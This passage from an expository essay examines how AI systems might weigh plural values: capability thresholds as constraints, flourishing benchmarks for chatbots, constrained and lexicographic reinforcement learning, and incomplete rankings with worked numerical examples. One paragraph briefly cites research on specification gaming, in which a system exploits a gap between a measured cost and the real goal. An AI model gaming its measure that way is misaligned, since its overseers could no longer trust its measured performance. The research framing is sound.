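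In one of the four-agent worlds, the product of equality and productivity was 12% higher under the planner than under a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, even though the agents learned to lower their taxes by shifting income between years. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports 47% more equality and 11% less productivity than in a free market without taxes. Those changes raise the product by about 31%.

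This reward includes equality, but it can still rise when the poorest agent loses income. Suppose four agents have incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 40. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, with the result scaled to be 0 when one agent has everything. Equality is then 0.67, and the reward, which is equality times total income, is 67. If the incomes change to 5, 35, 35 and 40, equality rises to 0.70 and the reward to 80. A planner maximizing this reward would favor the second distribution, even though the poorest agent has lost half its income.

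The product also leaves out how hard the agents work. The planner can't drive them to exhaustion, even though the first theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell might lead one to expect it to, because it controls only the tax rates and the agents decide how much to work. An omitted good is safer when the people who value it keep control over it, which is a reason to limit what a system can decide as well as what it maximizes. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to the real world, which their simulation greatly simplifies.

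### Benchmarks of flourishing for chatbots

Some developers now score chatbots on several dimensions of a good life. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a project directed by the technology company Gloo. It has 1,229 questions on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some have a correct answer, and other language models score the answers to the rest, each in the role of an expert on one dimension. Every dimension gets three scores: one for correct answers, one for its open questions, and one for how well answers to other questions serve it. The geometric mean of these three is the dimension's score, and the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores is the overall score.

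They chose the geometric mean so that "strong performance in one area cannot mask weaknesses in another". The results don't support this. OpenAI's o3 ranked first of 28 models with a score of 72, although it scored only 43 on faith. A simple average would have given it 73, so the geometric mean lowered its score by less than two points. Had it scored 20 on faith, its overall score would have been 64, still among the top eleven. Including faith affected the score more than the choice of mean, since o3 would have scored 78 without it. Gloo's partners added that dimension to a Harvard framework that treats religious community as a path to flourishing, not as a part of it.

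Within each dimension, the benchmark takes a simple average of the scores on open questions, each of which could come from a different person who needs advice. An answer that promotes harm scores 0, the same as one that avoids the question. On the roughly 57 open questions about health, o3 averaged 92. One harmful answer among them would have lowered its overall score by about 0.06 points.

A later version, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026), keeps the geometric mean but changes the idea of flourishing. It cuts the set to 807 questions and has the judges score 20 models by both general and Christian criteria. The models scored about 17 points lower by the Christian criteria, and 31 points lower on faith. The choice of criteria changed the scores far more than switching between the two kinds of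 mean would have changed o3's.

Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) covers 36 models, the best of which score 83 or 84 by the general criteria. It also contains an example of a misleading average. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the average score by the Christian criteria rose in six of the seven dimensions and held steady in the seventh. But of the only five models tested both times, two fell by 4 and 5 points, two stayed the same and one gained 2. Gloo thinks the averages most likely rose because it had added new models with higher scores and could no longer test some of the weakest ones.

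## Can minimum thresholds serve as constraints instead of quantities to maximize?

A large enough gain for four residents made up for the fifth resident's loss of political voice, even in a geometric mean. A designer who objects to this can take political voice out of the score and forbid any plan that leaves someone's voice below 40. The system then maximizes something else among the remaining plans. This rule is a constraint, a condition that an option must meet before the system may consider it. It resembles Nussbaum's thresholds because a surplus of health cannot make up for failing to meet the minimum for voice.

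### Minimums and equal shares

Nussbaum says that legislators and the courts that interpret a nation's constitution should set the thresholds at a level that is "aspirational but not utopian". She doesn't settle whether the level should be the same everywhere. Setting it lower for poor nations seems disrespectful to people who happen to be born there, but a uniform level would oblige richer nations to pay part of the cost, and it might deny each nation the freedom to interpret the capabilities in the light of its own history.

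Nussbaum offers only a partial theory of justice, so she leaves open most questions about inequality above the threshold. She doesn't choose between theories that demand strict equality and Rawls's theory, which accepts inequalities only where they raise the position of the worst-off. For material goods, a minimum may be all that dignity requires. If everyone has decent, ample housing, she doesn't see why everyone must have the same type.

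Political entitlements are different because, in her view, an unequal share is itself an affront to the person who gets less. A country that gave women half as many votes as men would insult them, no matter how much those votes allowed them to do. So would a country that arranged the working week around the Christian holy day and let employers fire Jews and Seventh-day Adventists for refusing to work on Saturdays. Schooling may come close to this, since children whose opportunities are plainly worse than others' seem to suffer unfairness even when they are above the minimum.

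The town's minimum of 40 for political voice is therefore insufficient on its own. It would allow a policy that gave men 90 and women 45. A rule that required only equality would reject that policy but accept one that left everyone at 20. The town needs both rules, and it has to apply them to each resident's figures.

### London and Heidari's two conditions

The fullest formal statement of a capability constraint for AI is London and Heidari's. To the list of functionings *b* and the capability set *Q*, they add a function *r* that rates each *b* on the ten central capabilities, and a threshold vector *θ*, which is a list of ten minimums. The set that matters for basic entitlements is

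*Q*\* = { *b* in *Q* : *r*(*b*) is at least *θ* in every entry }

The minimums don't depend on a person's wealth or society, but they may depend on her personal characteristics, because a profound disability can make some of them, such as control over one's environment, impossible to meet.

**Condition 1.** If *Q*\* contained at least one way of living before an interaction, it must still contain one afterwards.

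An interaction is anything a person or an AI system does that changes another person's resources or characteristics, or the conditions of her society. The definition therefore covers people who never use the system, such as a job applicant who doesn't know that a program has rejected her.

The other condition concerns her own idea of a good life. A function *v* rates each way of living with one number for each of her considered goals. Sen used a single number, but London and Heidari use a list because they don't want to assume that everything she values fits on one scale. One way of living beats another only if it dominates it on her goals. The ways of living that no available alternative beats form the set *M*(*Q*, *v*).

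**Condition 2.** For every way of living in *M*(*Q*, *v*), she must still have one afterwards that is at least as good on every goal.

A hypothetical resident shows how the conditions differ. She has a minimum of 40 for both health and voice, and she rates her two goals, career and family, from 0 to 10.

| Way of living | Health | Political voice | Career | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office job | 60 | 50 | 8 | 3 |
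| Part-time job | 55 | 45 | 4 | 7 |
| Very long hours | 30 | 50 | 9 | 2 |
| Light work in another town | 70 | 60 | 3 | 3 |

Every way of living except the very long hours is in *Q*\*. Every one except the light work is in *M*, because the office job dominates the light work on her goals. If an employer's scheduling program leaves her only the light work, Condition 1 still holds, since that life meets both minimums, but Condition 2 fails. Condition 2 also fails if the program removes only the very long hours, because no other option gives her a career score of 9. London and Heidari would let society forbid some very dangerous choices, but only where it can justify the paternalism.

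London and Heidari don't intend the model to automate compliance, which they expect would raise serious ethical and technical difficulties. Judging by the table, a program would need information on every life open to the resident, how each rates on ten capabilities, and which goals she would endorse on reflection, rather than just the preferences she shows that day. The model also covers only the moment of the interaction and doesn't rank the claims of different people. If someone is already below a minimum, London and Heidari add only that the interaction must not make her access worse.

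### Four policies with a minimum of 40

Policy B scores 20 for political voice, so a minimum of 40 rules it out. Policies A, C and D pass, and the minimum doesn't help choose among them. The town can then choose the policy with the highest plain average, which is A at 58.3.

The constraint makes the result much less sensitive to the choice of weights. Without it, A won only if voice carried between about 47% and 50% of the total weight, with health and schooling sharing the rest equally. With B excluded, A wins whenever voice carries less than 50%.

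This stability comes with a sharp cutoff at 40. If B's voice score were 39.9, B would still be excluded, but at 40 it would be eligible again and would win easily with an average of 71.7. A measurement error of a tenth of a point could therefore decide which policy the town adopts, which is a serious problem because political voice scores are so uncertain.

### Putting minimums in order

Several algorithms let a system learn with minimum thresholds. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method in which the designer ranks the objectives by importance and sets a threshold for each one except the last. Any score above its threshold counts as equal to the threshold. The system compares two options on the most important objective and moves down the list only when they tie.

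Suppose the town puts voice first and health second, each with a threshold of 40, and schooling last. Policies A, C and D tie on voice and health, so A wins on schooling. If voice comes last, D wins. Policy B ranks last in every order.

As Tercan and Prabhu point out, the order of the thresholds makes no difference if some option meets them all. Otherwise, it can matter a great deal. Suppose the only options are B, which scores 95 for health, 80 for schooling and 20 for voice, and policy E from the discussion of tragic choices, which scores 15, 20 and 30. If voice comes first, the system chooses E for its higher voice score, without considering its much lower scores for health and schooling. If health comes first, it chooses B. Nussbaum gives no such order for her ten capabilities, so a designer would have to supply one.

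A related method replaces the threshold with a slack, the amount by which an option may fall short of the best available. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a procedure that keeps every strategy within the slack on the most important objective, then, from those, every strategy within the slack on the next, and so on. The best score for voice is D's 60, so a slack of 15 keeps A and D, and A is then chosen because it scores higher on health. But if a new policy offered 80 for voice, the same slack would rule out both A and D, although nobody living under them would have lost anything. Tercan and Prabhu compare asking for a trip that takes at most 20% longer than the fastest route with asking to arrive within 30 minutes. An entitlement is like the 30-minute limit, because what a society owes someone doesn't depend on how much better it could do for others.

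Such a rule can be hard to learn. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation, and it builds each estimate from the estimates for the next situation. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a thresholded version, which caps every estimate at its threshold. Tercan and Prabhu explain that the usual way of building estimates is not valid with thresholds, so the method loses its guarantee of finding the best strategy.

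One known failure is that the algorithm ignores rewards already collected. Suppose each pupil should get 40 hours of tutoring a year, and by June a pupil has had 30. The algorithm ranks a plan with 40 more hours above one with 10 more, and spends money on tutoring that could have gone to health. Counting past hours as part of the pupil's present situation would fix this. Tercan and Prabhu found another large group of failures in tasks where the main aim is to reach a goal and the other aims concern how the system gets there. They propose adjusting the strategy directly, in steps that improve the most important unmet aim without giving up those above it. They tested this on cases where the older method had failed, and claim only that it has the potential to solve the problems.

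### The price inside a constraint

Designers who don't want to order their minimums can use a constrained Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the system maximizes one total while keeping others within limits. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as

maximize *J*(*π*) subject to *J*<sub>C</sub>(*π*) ≤ *d*

where *π* is a strategy, *J* is its expected total reward, *J*<sub>C</sub> is its expected total cost, and *d* is the limit. Training usually turns this back into a single score. As *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains, the system trains on the reward *R* − *λ* × *C*, where *λ* is a number called the Lagrange multiplier. The training procedure raises *λ* while the system is breaking the limit and lowers it while there is room to spare. So *λ* is a price, the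 amount of reward that the system must gain to make up for one more unit of cost.

In the town, suppose the system maximizes health plus schooling, provided that voice is at least 40. The training score is

health + schooling + *λ* × (voice − 40)

and the table shows how the winner depends on *λ*. Policy C is missing because A beats it at every price.

| *λ* | A | B | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
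| 0 | 130 | 175 | 100 | B |
| 1.7 | 138.5 | 141 | 134 | B |
| 1.9 | 139.5 | 137 | 138 | A |
| 2.1 | 140.5 | 133 | 142 | D |

Suppose *λ* starts at 0. Each round, it rises by 0.001 for every point voice is below 40 and falls by 0.001 for every point voice is above 40. At first the system picks B, whose voice score is 20 points short, so *λ* rises by 0.02 a round. After about 90 rounds it passes 1.8 and the system switches to A. Voice is now 5 points above the minimum, so *λ* falls by 0.005 a round until the system switches back to B. In the long run the system picks A about four times for every time it picks B.

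That is the correct solution to the problem as the designer posed it, because the limit applies to the *expected* total. With an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of B, expected voice is exactly 40 and expected health plus schooling is 139, compared with 130 for A alone. But Nussbaum's thresholds concern what each person is owed, so an average of 40 doesn't satisfy them for a resident whose voice score is 20. The designer can avoid the mixture by limiting the expected number of missed minimums to zero. Another approach limits a measure that gives bad outcomes extra weight. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) develops this approach and notes that training with multipliers generally solves such problems only approximately, although it proves that its own version is exact under certain conditions.

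The rate of 1.8 points of health or schooling per point of voice follows from the minimum and the available policies. Nobody in the town chose it. If B offered 10 points less schooling, the rate would be 1.4, even though nobody's view of political voice had changed. Setting a minimum lets a designer choose the level of voice, whereas with weights she would choose the rate and have to accept whatever level resulted.

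The multiplier *λ* is usually finite. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on a standard result that the multipliers have an upper bound if some available strategy meets the limits with room to spare, as A does. The argument that a finite multiplier turns every constraint into a trade-off is weak for a trained system that meets the minimum in every case, since the multiplier was only used to find a strategy that doesn't trade the minimum away. The argument is stronger if training ends early or the designer caps the multiplier, as *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. If the town set the cap at 1.5, *λ* could never reach 1.8, and the system would always choose B.

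The same paper gives each agent its own multiplier, which would suit Nussbaum's demand that we consider people one by one. A shortfall for one resident would then raise that resident's multiplier and could not be hidden in an average. With ten capabilities and 10,000 residents, though, the system would need 100,000 multipliers, each requiring data on one capability of one person.

### Priority methods in 2025 and 2026

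Recent work has tried to fix some of these faults. One is the alternation between strategies, which leaves the designer without a single strategy to deploy. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds a term that steadies the multiplier. This gives a guarantee for the final strategy, but it introduces a small, known error into the problem being solved. Another fault arises when the constraints conflict. *LPPG-RL* (2025) points out that an unordered set of conflicting constraints has no solution, and that even very large weights don't guarantee that the higher priorities are met. Its method imposes a strict order at each training step, so someone still has to supply the order.

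A system that learned on a real town could also leave residents without a vote in its early attempts. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes in a short review that the slack-based algorithms of 2022 are proven to converge under stated assumptions but are not guaranteed to be safe while they learn. *LexiSafe* (2026) avoids live experiments by learning from stored records, first for safety and then for performance, though it still allows a budget of total violations.

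Another option is masking, which removes forbidden actions before the system chooses. According to the review of the mother-child proposal, safety can then have priority in every decision while the system goes on learning. In the town, a program would delete B and let the system rank the rest. The protection is only as reliable as the program that decides what to delete, and some of these programs rely on learned models.

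Designers can also use hard caps on costs. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) keeps the multiplier fixed and shows that, in one simulated cleaning task, capping a measured cost guarantees a certain level of real performance. The guarantee comes from an equation specific to that task, in which the researchers created the gap between the measure and the real goal, and nobody has such an equation for political voice.

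Developers have begun to apply priorities to language models too. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) presents a training method that protects one primary objective, such as safety over helpfulness, and recommends that later users check that the hierarchy fits their needs.

Calling a reward "lexicographic" doesn't guarantee such protection. *EvoIdeator* (2026), a system that trains a language model to propose scientific ideas, uses a checklist with five primary and four secondary items, each worth 0 or 1. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items met. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items met. An idea that meets every item therefore earns 5, while one that misses two primary items and meets all the others earns 7. According to the paper, counting all the items should encourage progress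 early in training, but the published formula gives the worse idea a higher reward. A town could make the same mistake with minimums, and would find it by testing the formula on a few invented cases.

### When some people can't reach the minimum

A constraint gives no guidance when no option can meet it, and real towns have residents who can't be brought up to every minimum at once. Suppose three residents score 39, 38 and 10 for health, and the town can raise their scores by a total of 3 points. Two simple rules for dividing the points lead to opposite choices.

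| Rule | Who gets the points | Result | People below 40 | Sum of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest people below 40 | 1 to the resident at 39, 2 to the resident at 38 | 40, 40, 10 | 1 | 900 |
| Smallest sum of squared shortfalls | All 3 to the resident at 10 | 39, 38, 13 | 3 | 734 |

If the town had no points to give but could move them between residents, a system using the rule that counts people would take a point from the resident at 10 to lift the resident at 39 over the line. Squaring the shortfalls prevents this, because a point then counts for more when it goes to someone further below the line. At these scores, a small gain for the resident at 10 reduces the sum 15 times as fast as the same gain for the resident at 38. Squaring therefore brings back a trade-off rate, this time between people, because the system would use up to 15 times as many resources for the first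 gain as for the second, but no more.

The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a widely used method for counting shortfalls in several dimensions, and UNDP's Multidimensional Poverty Index is based on it. The analyst sets a minimum for each dimension and chooses how many dimensions a person must fall short in to count as poor. The main figure is the share of people who are poor, multiplied by the average share of dimensions in which the poor fall short. The table applies this method to four invented residents, with a minimum of 40 in each column.

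| Resident | Health | Schooling | Political voice | Shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 60 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 39 | 60 | 55 | 1 |
| 3 | 38 | 30 | 50 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 3 |

If a person must fall short in at least two dimensions to count as poor, residents 3 and 4 are poor. Half the residents are poor, and they fall short in five-sixths of the dimensions on average, so the figure is 0.42 (1/2 × 5/6). Raising resident 3's schooling to 40 would cut it to 0.25, because resident 3 would no longer count as poor and their remaining shortfall in health would be left out. Lifting resident 4 over one minimum would cut it only to 0.33. A system that minimized this figure would help resident 3 before resident 4.

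The designer can soften this by counting anyone who misses even one minimum, which is also closer to Nussbaum's view. Alkire and Foster's family of measures includes versions that use the depth of each shortfall or its square. With the squared version and the two-dimension cutoff, resident 4 accounts for about 95% of the total.

Stein uses a similar case against Nussbaum, with lifespans in place of scores. Person A will die 40 years short of a normal lifespan, and help would add 20 years. B will die 50 years short, and help would add 5. C and D will each die 2 years short, and help would bring both up to the full span. The town can help only A, only B, or C and D together. It would help A to add the most years of life, B to put the worst-off first, or C and D to bring as many people as possible up to the threshold. Nussbaum's theory doesn't determine which option the town should take. She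 calls what to do when a nation can't secure everything "a purely practical question", and Stein replies that who gets a scarce organ transplant is plainly a question of justice.

A legislature can tolerate this gap because its members can argue over each case as it comes. An optimizing system will apply some rule in every case, so if the designer doesn't choose one deliberately, who gets the 3 points will depend on incidental details of the code.

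### Small risks

No policy is certain to keep every resident above 40, so the minimum has to apply to the chance of falling below that level. If reducing that chance has strict priority, tiny differences in risk decide almost every choice, as they did with the risk of losing the vote. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this difficulty for absolute moral rules, and Michael Huemer raised a similar one for lexical priority.

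If the constraints ignore small risks, what they permit depends on whether a system checks acts separately or together. Suppose the town permits any act that has at most a 1% chance of pushing a given resident below a minimum. Closing a bus line carries a 0.6% chance, and so does moving a clinic, and the two risks are independent. Each act is permissible, but doing both is not, because the chance that at least one pushes the resident below a minimum is 1 − 0.994 × 0.994, or about 1.2%. A system that checks each act separately will do both, while one that checks the whole plan will refuse. With ten such acts, the chance rises to nearly 6%.

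Jackson and Smith used cases with this structure to argue against cutoffs on probability. The best reply is to apply the limit to everything the system does over a fixed period, as a constrained Markov decision process can. That removes the contradiction, but the town then has a limited allowance of risk. Once closing the bus line has used 0.6%, the clinic can't move, even if moving it would do far more good than closing the bus line did. The system has to decide which act should use the allowance, and it does this through the multiplier, which sets how much good an act must do for each unit of risk. The length of the period is another choice that no theory of capabilities settles. Even a strict-looking limit of 1% per resident per year would allow about 100 people in a town of 10,000 to fall below a minimum every year.

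Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit argue that governments must provide capabilities that people can count on in the future, which they call capability security. Nussbaum illustrates this with Vasanti, who could find work and look after her health while living on a loan from her brothers, but they could have demanded the money back or turned her out at any time. A later loan from a women's organization gave her the same opportunities without that danger. On this view, a resident who scores 45 today but may score 10 next year is not safely above the threshold, and the town also owes her a limit on that risk.

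*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends lexical priority for AI systems. In its example, a robot may refuse to fetch coffee by car if driving would break a higher-priority rule against killing. The paper acknowledges that such rules are much harder to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes uncertain, and suggests adding safeguards that can move the system into a safe state. A robot may reach such a state by stopping its car on the roadside, but a town's budget has no equivalent, because residents also lose capabilities when the clinic stays shut and the payments stop.

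### What a minimum can cost

Stein's main objection is that Nussbaum's theory requires spending on needs that no amount of money can meet, long after the money has stopped doing much good, because it gives needs below the threshold absolute priority over everything above it. He calls these needs insatiable entitlements. For example, some people won't live to a normal age even if a society spends everything on them, yet one more hospital or research project could always add a little time or a small chance of a cure. Stein also points out that every country fails to bring everyone up to the threshold, though Nussbaum writes as if only desperate countries do.

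If a minimum can't be reached, its multiplier keeps rising. Suppose one resident's health score is 30 and nothing can raise it to 40. The system misses the minimum by 10 points in every round, so at the rate used earlier the multiplier rises by 0.01 each time. After 10,000 rounds, a point of health for this resident counts for as much as 100 points of anything else. Eventually the system moves the whole budget to this resident to gain a hundredth of a point. The cap that seemed to undermine the minimum in the choice between A and B would limit the damage here. A designer has to set the cap without knowing which kind of case will come up.

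Richard Arneson's objection in "Good Enough Is Not Good Enough" applies to the threshold itself. He considers a principle that gives strict priority to bringing as many people as possible up to a good-enough level. Under this principle, gains that don't change the number of people at that level have no weight until nobody else can reach it. If that level is 40, raising someone from 10 to 39 would have to wait until a person at 39 had gained one more point, and so would any benefit, however large, for people already at 40. Stein notes that Nussbaum never adopted this principle, so the objection applies more directly to a designer who maximizes the number of people who reach the threshold than to her.

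Nussbaum would take affordability into account when setting thresholds. This works for schooling, where a nation can decide how many years to provide free of charge. Stein explains that it works badly for life and health, because a single level for everyone would have to be absurdly low before the most seriously ill could reach it. The level could instead be lowered for some people, but Nussbaum refuses to do this for people with severe disabilities, since it would let governments easily avoid a difficult and expensive duty. London and Heidari let the minimum vary with a person's characteristics, but they don't explain by how much. If the town lowers it until the cost is reasonable for the benefit, it is weighing benefits again, which Stein thinks it should have done openly from the start.

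He also thinks Nussbaum does this already. She supports expensive one-to-one help for disabled children in rich countries and universal primary school in poor ones. Disabled children are below the threshold in both, but the difference makes sense if the same money could pay a teacher in a poor country for thirty children who would otherwise have no school.

Wolff and De-Shalit's idea of fertile functionings, which bring other capabilities with them, gives her a reply that doesn't rely on adding up welfare. Credit, education and land can all be fertile. Land, for example, can give a woman a way out of a violent home. A government that can't do everything should start with these and with removing what Wolff and De-Shalit call corrosive disadvantages, which lead to others. Domestic violence was corrosive in Vasanti's life because it damaged her health, her friendships and her ability to plan.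 This gives a reason to fund primary schools before a treatment that adds a few days of life, without claiming that the dying patient matters less.

The reply determines the order of spending but doesn't limit it. After the town has paid for every fertile program, the insatiable needs remain and still take priority over anything above the threshold. The approach also favors people who can build on what they get. A loan does most for someone who has a marketable skill and is healthy enough to work, so a system that ranked residents by how far the benefits of help would spread might leave the resident who scores 10, 20 and 15 until last.

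## Can a system choose well when its ranking of outcomes is incomplete?

The minimum of 40 removed policy B and left A, C and D. The town then chose among them with a plain average, although nobody had justified its weights. The town could instead let the system rank two policies only when every reasonable set of weights ranks them the same way, which would leave some pairs unranked.

Dominance is the simplest case. A beats C in every column, so A ranks higher whatever the weights. No other policy in the table dominates another, because B has the best health and schooling but the worst voice, while D has the best voice but the worst health and schooling. Dominance alone removes only C. Adding the minimum also removes B, which leaves A and D.

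Dominance also doesn't depend on the choice of scale. Moving the bottom of the health scale from 40 years to 20 changes every health score, but the policy with the longer life expectancy still scores higher.

### Maximal options

Sen (2016) argues in *Reason and Justice* that people can finish reasoning about a choice without finding a best option. He calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. Once B and C are eliminated, A and D are both maximal, but neither is optimal. London and Heidari used maximality to look for ways of living that no available alternative beats.

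Sen imagines a man called Ashraf who can stop a terrorist group from destroying the historic city of Nineveh, where nobody would be killed, or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Ashraf may think about this as hard as anyone could and still be unable to rank the two outcomes or call them equally bad. He can rank other pairs, and would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria. Many readers will put the thousand lives first without hesitating, so their ranking is more complete than Ashraf's, but Sen needs only to show that careful thought can leave a ranking incomplete.

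Sen calls a gap in a ranking tentative if more information or reflection might close it, and assertive if not. Buridan's ass starved because it couldn't tell which of two haystacks was better. One probably was better, so the gap was tentative, but the ass still had good reason to eat from either rather than starve.

An AI system should handle the two kinds of incompleteness differently. If the town's figures for political voice come from a small survey, a larger survey might show that A is better than D. If the residents already accept the figures and still can't rank the policies, another survey would waste money. In both cases the town may have to act without a complete ranking, which Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls "decisional inescapability".

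### How often the weights agree

Suppose two options have independent scores, so that each is equally likely to be ahead on any dimension. The chance that a particular option leads on all *d* dimensions is (1/2)<sup>*d*</sup>, and either option could be the leader, so the chance that one dominates the other is

2 × (1/2)<sup>*d*</sup>

The last column of the table shows how many of 100 such options, on average, no other option dominates.

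| Dimensions | Chance that one of two options dominates the other | Options left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 25% | 14 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 44 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 94 |

With ten dimensions, the length of Nussbaum's list, the system would discard about six options and return the rest.

Restricting the range of weights makes it possible to rank more pairs. If the residents agree only that political voice should carry less than 40% of the total weight, A ranks above D however they divide the rest between health and schooling. If voice carries more than about 57%, D always ranks above A. Between those figures, the ranking depends on how they divide the rest.

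Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove that a partial ranking can be represented by some set of weights if it is transitive, agrees with dominance, and meets versions of the independence and continuity conditions from expected utility theory. The town's minimum of 40 violates the continuity condition, so the system has to apply it separately, before it uses the weights to compare outcomes.

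Foster and colleagues also measure how far the weights can move before a ranking reverses. They keep part of the initial weight fixed and let the rest go to any dimension. If a quarter is free to move and the weights start at one third each, every weight can range from 25% to 50%. The robustness of a ranking is the largest free share that never reverses it:

robustness = *m* / (*m* + *c*)

Here *m* is the margin at the initial weights, and *c* is the largest margin by which the ranking reverses at any weights. If it never reverses, robustness is 100%. At equal weights, A leads D by 5 points. If all the weight goes to voice, D leads by 15, so the robustness of A's lead is 5/(5 + 15), or 25%.

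They applied this to the older, arithmetic version of the HDI with data for 2004.

| Comparison | Margin | Largest reversal | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia above Sweden | 0.006 | none | 100% |
| Iceland above the United States | 0.012 | 0.031 | 27.9% |
| Ireland above Canada | 0.006 | 0.037 | 14.3% |

Australia and Ireland led their rivals by the same margin, but only Australia's lead would have held under any change of weights. Across all 177 countries, 69.7% of comparisons were fully robust, meaning that one country dominated the other, and about 92% had a robustness of at least 25%. If scores on the different dimensions had been independent, only 25% of comparisons would have been fully robust.

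The difference comes from correlation, since countries with high incomes also tend to have long lives and good schools. With two dimensions, the share of pairs in which one option dominates can be calculated exactly from Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs on which the dimensions agree minus the share on which they disagree. If tau is 0, one option dominates in half the pairs, and if it is 0.8, in 90% of them. Foster, McGillivray and Seth, in *Composite Indices*, study the link between correlation and dominance for the HDI and for indices of economic freedom and environmental performance.

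The HDI figure is probably too optimistic for a system that plans. Countries differ greatly in wealth, whereas a town's policies compete for one budget, so more of one good often means less of another. The ten highest-ranked countries are closer to the town's position, and only 4 of the 45 pairs among them were fully robust. *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness* (Seth and McGillivray, 2016) compares countries with their own past, which is how a town would judge whether its system was helping. More than two-thirds of the improvements in countries' HDI between 1980 and 2013 were not robust to the paper's alternative weights.

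### Three problems with hiding a hard choice

The efficient frontier, the set of options that no other option dominates, doesn't show which choices among them are hard. Wang calls this the identification problem. A system that adds up weighted objectives always gets a winner or a tie, while one that lists the frontier can keep options that are clearly worse. Preventing the Holocaust doesn't dominate having a piece of cake, because only the second option includes cake, yet the choice isn't hard. The frontier also looks the same whether a shopper is indifferent between two baskets of fruit or unable to rank them.

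A system's own hesitation is no better as a signal. If it gives two actions 50% probability each, the cause may be a tie or missing information. Chatbots do say that a choice is hard and can explain why, but Wang replies that they are predicting text, not weighing objectives of their own. A resident who wants advice may not care about that distinction. Wang also argues, more practically, that data on people's choices rarely distinguish a hard choice from a tie or uncertainty, so a chatbot has little data from which to learn the difference.

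Three failures of alignment follow, in Wang's view.

- **Blockage.** Experts could agree completely about which values matter and still hold that no precise set of weights is the correct one. A system that needs precise weights can't follow them.
- **Untrustworthiness.** Sartre's pupil had to choose between his mother and the Free French. If he had found this easy, we would think something was wrong with him, and we may feel the same about a system that never finds a choice hard.
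- **Unreliability.** Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it by thinking the choice over. A system that learns from the booking can't tell which.

Blockage is the most serious problem for a capability index because it remains even if everyone is well informed and agrees. Untrustworthiness is a less serious problem because it concerns our feelings about the system, and Wang concedes that we have long used ordinary software that can't recognize hard choices either. Wang thinks this problem matters more for AI agents because they are more general and people supervise them less closely.

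### An ensemble of weights

Wang sketches a solution that uses several reward models with slightly different weights. If they all score the same option highest, the system prefers it. Otherwise, it reports a hard choice. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person's mixed judgements to a jury in which each member has a permissible ranking.

The table applies the idea to the town using two models. One puts 0.45 of the weight on political voice and the other puts 0.55, and both divide the rest equally among the other capabilities.

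| Weight on voice | A | D | D with 1 more point of health | D with 6 more points of health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 56.0 | 54.5 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| 0.55 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 55.7 | 56.9 |

The models rank A and D differently, and still do after D gains one point of health, so the system passes the small-improvement test, which no single score can pass. A gain of six points is enough to make D the winner in both rows.

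Someone still has to choose 0.45 and 0.55 as the limits, and a slightly wider range would turn some firm verdicts into hard choices. But a range is easier to defend than a single number because the residents only have to agree on which weights are unreasonable. Wang warns that an ensemble may be slow and expensive. That is likely if each model is a large neural network, but a system with separate scores for each capability only needs to compare options at the most extreme permitted weights. Foster and colleagues show that if two options rank the same way at all of those extremes, they rank the same way at every weight in between.

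The voting method also affects which options remain. The three options from the discussion of weighted sums scored (0, 10), (4.5, 4.5) and (10, 0). If each model picks only its highest-ranked option, none will pick the balanced one, and a council that sees only those picks won't know about it. The system should discard an option only when every model ranks the same alternative above it. Neither of the other two options beats the balanced one at all weights, so it stays on the list.

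### Committing to an option

Wang's resolution problem arises once a system can report that A and D are a hard choice. Resolving a hard choice means coming to have a preference where there was none, through deliberation and without learning any new facts. If Sartre's pupil had thought it through and joined the Free French, he would have changed what he cared about. A system could always toss a coin or fall back on one set of weights, but Wang knows of no technology that lets a system revise its own objectives as people revise theirs.

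Chang and Bryce Goodman, a philosopher at Oxford, think people should make such choices. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that ethics, law and economics all go wrong by leaving out parity, her fourth relation between options. She thinks many hard choices are between options that are on a par, and in *Human in the Loop!* she wants machines to recognize these cases. She allows a coin toss when the options are incomparable, the machine is uncertain or the concepts are vague, but she holds that parity itself never makes one permissible. In her view, people should commit to one option, and the commitment gives them a reason they didn't have before.

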